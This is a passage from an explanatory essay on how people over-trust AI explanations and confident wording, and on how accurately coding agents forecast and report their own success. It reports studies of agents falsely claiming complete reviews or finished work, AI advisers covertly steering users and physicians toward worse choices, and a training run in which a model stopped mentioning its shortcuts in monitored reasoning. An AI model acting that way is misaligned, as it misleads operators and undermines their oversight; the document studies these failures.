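| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that traces and post-hoc explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations improve their judgement. Traces increased acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so they widened the gap between the two as much as two-sided explanations did. Summaries also increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, though by smaller margins. Only post-hoc explanations increased acceptance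 of wrong answers, by 4 points.

Palod and colleagues also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest with no explanation (47.3%) and lowest with two-sided explanations (40.9%).

None of these differences is very certain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so gaps of 7 or 8 points between groups could easily arise by chance. The apparent advantage of two-sided explanations over no explanation is one such gap. The comparison with post-hoc explanations is a little more encouraging, because two-sided explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6.

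One of the study's examples shows why two-sided explanations may have limited value. DeepSeek R1 had correctly solved an integral, and another model had to argue against the answer. The second model listed possible mistakes, such as a sign error, but identified none in the actual solution. Almost any answer can be criticized this way. For the refund agent, "the tests may not cover every currency" would be equally generic. The engineer would know where to look if the explanation said "none of the tests uses yen."

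Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They found post-hoc explanations helpful for understanding the AI 83% of the time, compared with 57% for traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly, partly because most of those answers were wrong. A trace that participants found unhelpful was therefore some evidence of a mistake. A post-hoc explanation can remove that evidence, which is a reason to be wary of judging explanations by user satisfaction.

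### The cost of checking

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offered an account in 2023 that could reconcile these results. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain from getting it right. On this account, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking easier. They tested this on 731 people who had to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. In hard mazes, an explanation that highlighted the AI's route reduced overreliance, because following the route takes much less effort than solving the maze. In easy mazes, people could find the exit themselves, so the explanation made little difference. Offering more money for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

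In a preliminary 2025 study, Shenghui Chen and colleagues asked people to judge plans made by a language model or by conventional planning software. Explanations helped people judge whether a plan was correct but had little effect on how much they trusted the planner. A plan is a sequence of steps, so an explanation can show a reader which step to examine. Valdemar Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab studied explanations that argued for false claims. These could be more persuasive than honest explanations, as Marusich and colleagues note, but were less persuasive when their logic was invalid. A reader can find a bad inference, like the contradiction about Brazil's population, without checking another source.

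The account may also explain why so few of Kim and colleagues' participants clicked on sources. Following a link takes only a moment, but participants were paid the same whether or not their answers were right. Lane found that screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's advice to reject a proposal on objective grounds overrode it more often, especially when the AI gave reasons. Whether an explanation helps or misleads people can depend on how closely they examine it.

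But the effort of checking an explanation cannot be the only factor. The lay participants in the skin study followed the AI more often when it gave reasons they could not assess. If only the effort of checking mattered, those reasons should have made little difference. An explanation can have two separate effects. It makes the answer seem more likely to be right, which increases acceptance of all answers, right or wrong. It may also make faults easier to find, which reduces acceptance only of wrong answers. The first effect seems to be stronger when lay people diagnose moles. With LSAT questions, the second was large enough for students to outperform the AI.

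Even the first effect is not universal. Spillner and colleagues found in 2026 that bogus explanations reduced agreement with an AI, unlike the empty reason at the photocopier. Lukassen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the trust people report can differ from how much they rely on a system. Perhaps participants noticed that the explanations were bogus, in which case reading them was an easy and effective check.

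The theory that explanations help when they are easy to check can be fitted to results after the fact, by assuming that any explanation that helped must have been easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort of checking directly, but most of the other experiments did not measure it. The theory also does not obviously explain why LSAT students did better with a language model's explanations than with those of experts. A stronger test would give people equally fluent explanations for the same answers and vary only how much work it takes to check them.

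Both effects could influence an engineer reviewing the refund agent's work. Suppose again that a full review takes half an hour and a missed fault takes twenty hours to fix. If the engineer thinks there is a 2% chance of a fault, skipping the review loses 24 minutes on average, which is less time than the review takes, so skipping it seems sensible. An explanation that allows an equally thorough check in five minutes makes checking worthwhile. But if the same explanation is so reassuring that the engineer now puts the chance of a fault at 0.3%, the expected loss falls to less than four minutes, and even the five-minute check no longer seems worthwhile.

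## Confident tone, hedging and length

An agent can also reassure a reader by sounding certain. It can convey confidence through tone, verbal hedges or stated probabilities. "Refunds now work in every currency" sounds confident without mentioning certainty. A verbal hedge is a phrase that marks doubt, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but", and a stated probability is a number, such as "I'm 90% sure this works". These signals can conflict within one report, for instance if an agent puts its chance of success at 60% and then describes the fix for ten paragraphs without expressing any doubt.

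People respond strongly to such phrases. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different opening words.

| Words before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
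| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be chance, but the difference between 4% and 96% is too large to be. People relied on "I would answer", which expresses no particular level of certainty, as often as on "I'm fairly sure". Readers seem to take the absence of doubt as a sign of moderate confidence, so even a report without hedges affects how much they rely on it.

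### The confidence heuristic

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) tested the confidence heuristic, the tendency to take a confident speaker for a knowledgeable one. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Stone told Wake Forest University that people think a more confident adviser has made more correct judgments, "even when that is not the case".

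Suppose two advisers each name the same ten stocks, and seven of them rise. One adviser gave every stock a 70% chance of rising and the other gave every stock 95%. Their picks are equally good, but a client who relies on the second adviser's estimates will bet too much on each stock.

Relying on a speaker's confidence can be sensible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people do so because, without other information, they assume confidence is a valid cue to whether someone is right. That assumption holds only if the speaker tends to sound more confident when right.

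The heuristic also has exceptions. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. But Price and Stone found some evidence that students who enjoyed thinking hard were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. Although reflective thinking and enjoyment of thinking are different traits, together the results make it hard to predict which operators would not rely on the heuristic.

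### When errors come to light

Confidence can reduce a speaker's credibility once the speaker is found to be wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people judge two witnesses to a car accident. According to The Psychologist, participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. The researchers warned that "the thirteenth stroke of the clock will cast the other twelve in doubt". The engineer's refund fix was also wrong, but it cast no doubt on the other twelve jobs because nobody had noticed the error.

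Adults judge advisers partly by calibration when they have evidence of it, but children may not. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six used confidence and accuracy to judge who was credible, but only adults discredited people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found in *Cheap talk and credibility* that when people could see how advisers had done, they gave little credibility to those who were confident and wrong. When feedback was unavailable or costly, people trusted confident advisers.

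Feedback on an agent's work often takes effort to get. The researchers told participants about the witnesses' mistake, but the engineer would have had to open the test files and notice that yen was missing.

The correction also depends on which errors are easy to see, and these may not be the important ones. The witnesses lost credibility about the accident because of a mistake about something else. Similarly, an agent that misspells a customer's name might lose more trust than one that miscalculates refunds nobody checks.

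*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed. The effect outlasted the interaction, and real-time feedback reduced it but did not eliminate it. So an engineer who reads confident reports all day may also become too sure of their own reviews, and prompt feedback may only partly help.

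### Satisfied users

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that asking users whether an agent was helpful is a weak way for a company to catch a misleading one. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*.

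The experiment gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions, either financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser, and rated them again. One group had a neutral adviser, a second had an adviser with a hidden aim, and a third had an adviser with both a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), advisers with a hidden aim earned 100 points if the user ended up with one bad option, 50 for another bad option and nothing for the best one.

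| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a worse option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: found the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional: switched to a worse option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: found the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

In the 2025 version's abstract, the neutral adviser's financial figure is 35.8%, which would make the effect smaller but still large. Adding tactics did not reliably make the advice more harmful.

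Suppose a company knows that half of its financial advisers have this hidden aim but don't use the tactics. A "helpful" rating would lower the chance that a given adviser has the aim only from 50% to 47%. An "unhelpful" rating would raise it to 84%, so complaints deserve attention even if praise is weak evidence. The 84% figure is uncertain because it depends on about one dissatisfied person in the neutral group and five in the hidden-aim group, with roughly 40 people in each.

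Without being asked, 13% of participants whose financial adviser had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose adviser also used tactics. The tactics may have made the steering easier to notice.

Professional expertise may not help much either. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians make decisions about cases in their own field, neurocritical care. Each physician used the same model under two sets of secret instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and one to steer them towards harmful ones. They made harmful decisions 2% of the time under the first set and 49% under the second. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision under the second set, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI, and only two physicians suspected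 systematic steering.

These experiments do not show how often ordinary agents mislead people, because most agents have no instructions to do so. But users can also miss a milder bias, such as flattery. In research described by Stanford University (2026), participants rated flattering and non-flattering AI models as equally objective.

### What the model's confidence is and what readers think it is

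A language model can have useful information about its own uncertainty that its prose does not convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information is lost. The main experiments involved 301 people in the United States and three models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw only the question and the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

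The calibration gap is the difference in ECE between the model's internal confidence and the readers' estimates, and the discrimination gap is the difference in AUROC. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers, ordinary wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2: ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o: ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
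| GPT-3.5: AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2: AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o: AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

When the models' answers were worded as usual, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence was a fairly good guide. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered all levels of internal confidence about evenly, which made the models do worse than usual. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the selected trivia questions but 85% of the larger set they came from, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it whatever the wording. The selection is less likely to explain why readers were worse than the models' internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, because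 both were tested on the same answers.

The second experiment varied how sure the explanations sounded ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and how long they were. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the shortest versions gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, without reasons. Readers' confidence was highest with long explanations and lowest with answers without reasons. But the longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons. An agent could therefore gain trust by padding its reports.

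To test whether honest wording would help, the researchers looked only at answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, "I am not sure" counted as a match if internal confidence was 65% or lower, and "I am sure" if it was above 75%. Matched wording closed about 71% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. With GPT-4o, readers became better calibrated than the model. Matched wording closed less of the discrimination gap, with reductions of 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o.

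These results would probably be somewhat worse on new data, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the data they were testing. For GPT-3.5, the average AUROC across all possible cut-offs was 0.649, still better than the 0.589 for ordinary wording. Nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond once they had learned to rely on the hedges.

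Matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An engineer who doubts a refund fix, however, can send it back without knowing how to write a correct one.

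### Hedges that do not track errors

In an earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong, and could look up anything they liked if they had doubts. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The hedges were equally likely to appear on right and wrong answers.

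| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement, confidence and the wish to use the system, and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures. Participants without AI were the most accurate, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

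A plausible explanation for the increase in accuracy is that hedging led participants to check more answers. The hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong, so accuracy would have stayed the same if participants had simply agreed less with right and wrong answers alike. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, and several participants said the AI's uncertainty had prompted them to look things up.

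The group that saw first-person hedges was about as accurate on unhedged answers (74%) as on hedged ones (76%), and both figures are well above the 64% for people who saw no hedges. The hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, which would also help explain why accuracy rose here but not in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, where participants had only their own knowledge and the model's answer to go on.

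### Should agents simply hedge more?

Microsoft recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and should be tested with a system's actual users. The simplest way to use hedges is to have an agent hedge everything it says.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of its jobs, but its confident reports lead an engineer to expect success 99% of the time. The agent then starts every report with "I'm not sure this works", and the engineer's estimate falls to 90%. The engineer's ECE improves from 0.09 to 0, but the AUROC stays at 0.5 because the hedge lowers the engineer's confidence to the same level for every job, whether it succeeded or failed.

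That can still be useful. If a review takes half an hour and a missed fault takes up twenty hours, as assumed earlier, the engineer would have skipped every review before and will now review every job. This saves 150 hours over 100 jobs. But one sentence about the agent's failure rate could have told the engineer the same thing. And because a warning on every report doesn't help the engineer tell which jobs have faults, the engineer may soon start to ignore it.

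Selective hedging could save more time. Suppose the agent hedges on 80% of its failures and 20% of its successes, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. The table shows the hours that reviews and missed faults would take up over 100 jobs, assuming reviews catch every fault.

| Policy | Agent fails at 10% | Agent fails at 5% | Agent fails at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip all reviews | 200 hours | 100 hours | 20 hours |
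| Review every job | 50 hours | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Review only hedged jobs | 53 hours | 31.5 hours | 14.3 hours |

When the agent fails at 10% of jobs, even fairly good hedges don't justify skipping reviews of unhedged jobs. About one in 37 of those jobs fails, and checking 37 jobs takes less time than fixing one missed fault. Hedges save the most time in this example when the agent fails at 5% of jobs. If the agent hedged every job equally, the engineer could only choose between the first two rows. At a 1% failure rate, equal hedging could waste 30 hours by scaring the engineer into reviewing everything.

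An AUROC of 0.80 is realistic for factual questions, where *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that models' confidence signals typically score between 0.70 and 0.85. Because discrimination is imperfect, a model in the paper's example would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. Readers may get even less from the hedges, since participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study had an AUROC below 0.70 with matched wording.

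Instructing a model to sound unsure can also change what it says. In an example from Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When instructed to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. In a shorter version, it ended by endorsing a wrong answer. An engineer who received invented doubts like these would waste time investigating them.

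*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that advisers can seem more expert by expressing less confidence on average and varying it more between predictions. An agent that hedges on randomly chosen tasks might therefore seem to know its limits when it does not.

Hedges help an operator choose what to review only if the agent hedges more often when it fails than when it succeeds. This may be harder to achieve in agents than in models that answer trivia questions. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration failures are particularly evident in agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, verify a result or ask for help.

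## How well agents predict and report their own success

At the end of a job, a coding agent has to judge whether many edits across several files produce a working change. It must then describe what it did, and an operator with little time may read only that description. The second premise, that fluency and confidence are weak evidence about whether this agent will succeed at this task, therefore depends on how well agents forecast their own success and how accurately they report their work.

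### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test that requires long code changes (107 lines across four files on average). One agent wrote the code for each task, and separate agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success before it wrote any code, at three points during the work, and after seeing the finished code change (the patch). Another reviewer had instructions to look for bugs in the finished patch before giving an estimate.

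| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted from the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC from the finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

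Every average forecast was far too high. The ordinary reviewers were also close to chance at telling good patches from bad ones, which is a bigger problem for an operator deciding what to check. But each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks, so the AUROC figures are imprecise. The AUROC for GPT's finished patches could be from 0.46 to 0.70, and 0.70 would be of some use.

For all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished patch, though none of the differences was significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. For example, one agent had to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The forecaster gave it a 45% chance of success. The main risk it named was that the agent would need the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the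 software qutebrowser builds on, and had nowhere to look it up. The reviewer noted that the patch added the new value and handled different software versions, judged the logic sound, and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

This is much like what happens when a person reads a tidy summary, but it may not be typical. If plausible patches generally reassured reviewers, average estimates should have risen once the patch existed, but they rose only for GPT, by about three points, and fell for the other two models.

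Claude's doubts during the work were no more helpful. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. The estimate fell by 46 percentage points on tasks that succeeded and 38 on tasks that failed, so an operator who stopped jobs when confidence dropped would have stopped a slightly larger share of the jobs that would have succeeded. Gemini's estimates became better at separating successes from failures as the work went on, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

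Asking the reviewer to look for bugs sometimes worked very well. One failed patch was supposed to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, return an extra identifier for each book. It added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave it 25%. Across all the failed tasks, the share given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% with the ordinary reviewer to 45% with the bug-hunting one.

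Some of that improvement came from lower estimates on all patches, good and bad. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the instruction to look for bugs helped no more than subtracting a constant would have. Gemini's fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16, so the instruction may have helped those models single out bad patches, but these differences could be due to chance. Looking for bugs also raised the cost per patch from 23 cents to 52.

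Kaddour and colleagues did not let any of the reviewers run the code, so that none would see test results. The experiment therefore measures how well a model judges code by reading it. An agent that can run the code, for example by issuing a test refund in yen, can get much better evidence if it does so.

### Do better models forecast better?

Greater ability reduces overconfidence almost automatically, because the same high forecasts come true more often. It need not improve discrimination.

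In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) looked for trends within the Llama, GPT and Claude model families. On 1,140 short programming tasks, every model overestimated its success, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. As general ability increased, only the Claude models became less overconfident and better at making these predictions.

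Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine work offers in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure, and the researchers chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut back to accepting about half, and its profits rose. It already had some ability to tell which tasks it could do, and it began turning down the less promising ones, though that ability did not improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting as before and made almost nothing. All the models still predicted success more than half the time after failing at half of their previous tasks.

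Barkan and colleagues had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic re-estimate their chance of success after every action on 499 longer tasks. Only four were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, the reverse of what Kaddour and colleagues saw in Claude Opus 4.5. The results may differ because Barkan's team asked the working agent about its own progress, while Kaddour's team asked a separate reviewer and told it to consider signs of confusion. In Barkan's study, models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

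The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Today's agents succeed at far more tasks, and that alone probably brings their average forecasts closer to the truth. Whether they have become better at spotting their own failures is harder to guess, because among the models Barkan and colleagues tested, more capable ones were not reliably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

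### Reports of work that never happened

Most operators see an agent's report of what it did, not its estimated probability of success. A wrong forecast may be an honest misjudgement, but an agent that reports reading a file it never opened is contradicting its own log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses such contradictions to define overclaiming without guessing at intent. Under its definition, an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. The quality of the work doesn't matter, and an agent that admits to leaving a job half done has not overclaimed.

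They gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted in every model's context window, and they asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. A program then identified from the log which files the agent had looked at. The test was lenient, since a file counted if the log contained even one line found in no other file. Finally, another model compared the agent's report with the list of files.

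The table shows the share of all runs that ended in each way, for four of the models and for all twelve together.

| | Looked at every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

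About two thirds of the reviews skipped at least one file. Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete review misleading if the agent claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap, and 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and it was no lower for more capable models within the Claude and GPT families.

Operators can learn a lot when an agent admits to a gap in its review, but a report with no admission is weak evidence that the review was complete. Assuming that no agent that looked at every file admitted to a gap, 988 of the 1,140 reports contained no admission. Of those, 37% came from complete reviews, compared with 32% of all reports. For GPT-5.6-luna, the figures are 23% and 22%, so the lack of an admission was almost useless as evidence of a complete review. For Claude Opus 5, they are 52% and 39%, which is better,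 but 48% of its reports with no admission still came from incomplete reviews.

The false claims also concealed real faults. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, while agents that had looked at every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their operators would at least have known to look again. Their rate was higher partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find.

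In another experiment, six models had to delegate parts of the work to subagents, which are agents that the main agent directs. More of the reviews then covered every file. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that still missed files were misleading.

These rates do not apply to agents' work in general, because Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered collections of files after simpler ones did not reliably lead agents to overclaim. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which could bias comparisons between companies. But their lenient test missed some shallow reviews. In 18% of the runs that counted as looking at every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

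### Reports from real projects

This definition might not cover the refund agent's report. The agent's tests were too limited to support its claim that refunds worked in every currency, but nothing in its log contradicted the claim. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, use a broader definition, under which a report is unfaithful if it makes false or unsupported claims about the agent's own actions and results.

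The study used conversations that programmers working on public projects had agreed to share. To find clear examples, the researchers first collected cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. This gave them 339 claims to classify. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to more than one category.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
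|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent said a tool prints no completion message in a trial run, but it does |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy because of a check on the old one |

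The first row shows that overstated success accounts for 69% of the errors that users noticed and agents conceded, not that agents overstate their success in 69% of reports. Users easily notice when a feature reported as working does not work, but they may never discover that an explanation of a bug was wrong. Overstated success therefore probably makes up a smaller share of all errors than of the errors counted here.

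To better estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues checked a separate random sample of 435 reports against the logs. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57. They may have missed some, because they could not settle claims where the logs were incomplete. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is less reliable than having two people label them independently. The programmers were also early adopters who chose to share their logs, and conversations that led to abandoned work may be missing.

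Many unfaithful reports described substantial real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and sent the result to a branch of the project. But the user had asked for the changes in a different copy of the project, which the agent had left unchanged. An operator who spot-checked the tests would have found them passing.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to check each claim in a report against the agent's log for the kinds of error in the table. Its published scores imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims in the comparison, or about one in five, were unfaithful. The detector caught 421 of these and raised 42 false alarms. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 289 and raised 78 false alarms. The logs therefore often contained enough evidence to catch unfaithful claims, but even a strong model missed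 many of them without guidance on what to look for. The true scores could be lower, because the researchers' labels and the detector may share some mistakes.

### Is overclaiming becoming less common?

Companies now publish some figures of their own in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. If that result carried over to ordinary use, the problem of agents misreporting their work would be well on its way to being solved.

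The honesty reported in Fable 5's system card did not carry over to the reviews in Smyth and colleagues' experiment, where the model falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of 100 runs. Both figures can be right, since a model can be honest about one kind of work and not another, so an operator cannot apply a system card's rate to a different job.

Anthropic's other disclosures are mixed. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the company's review of 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5, in which the model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic describes "a surprising number of cases" where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic says the later Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to assert things it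 knows to be false. None of these findings measures how often the models falsely claim to have finished a task, but they do not suggest steady progress.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed the false claims of an earlier model, o3, on graters that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company then tried to correct the behaviour by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. An agent may learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped early on a task it could have finished.

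Yang and colleagues also cite Tang and colleagues' large analysis of programmers' sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the problems with agents. That share could grow even if false reports were becoming rarer, as long as other problems were declining faster. The evidence so far fits a real improvement on some tests but not a general decline in false reports. Running the same test on successive generations of models would be a better way to find out whether they are declining than comparing different companies' figures.

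### Is written reasoning a better guide?

An operator who doubts a report could read the reasoning the model wrote while working. The refund agent might have noted there that no test used yen, then left this out of its summary. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) showed that a second model could catch far more cheating by reading an agent's reasoning than by watching only its actions and outputs.

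Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only as long as the model writes down what it is doing, and training can change this. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a good score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

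If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and unmentioned shortcuts would rise from 11 to 46. Someone tracking the problem by counting suspicious words would think it was going away.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the penalised run. That run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and even at the end the reasoning mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy may not be enough to keep such mentions in the reasoning. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalising a model for mentioning a cheat in its final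 answer also removed the mention from its reasoning.

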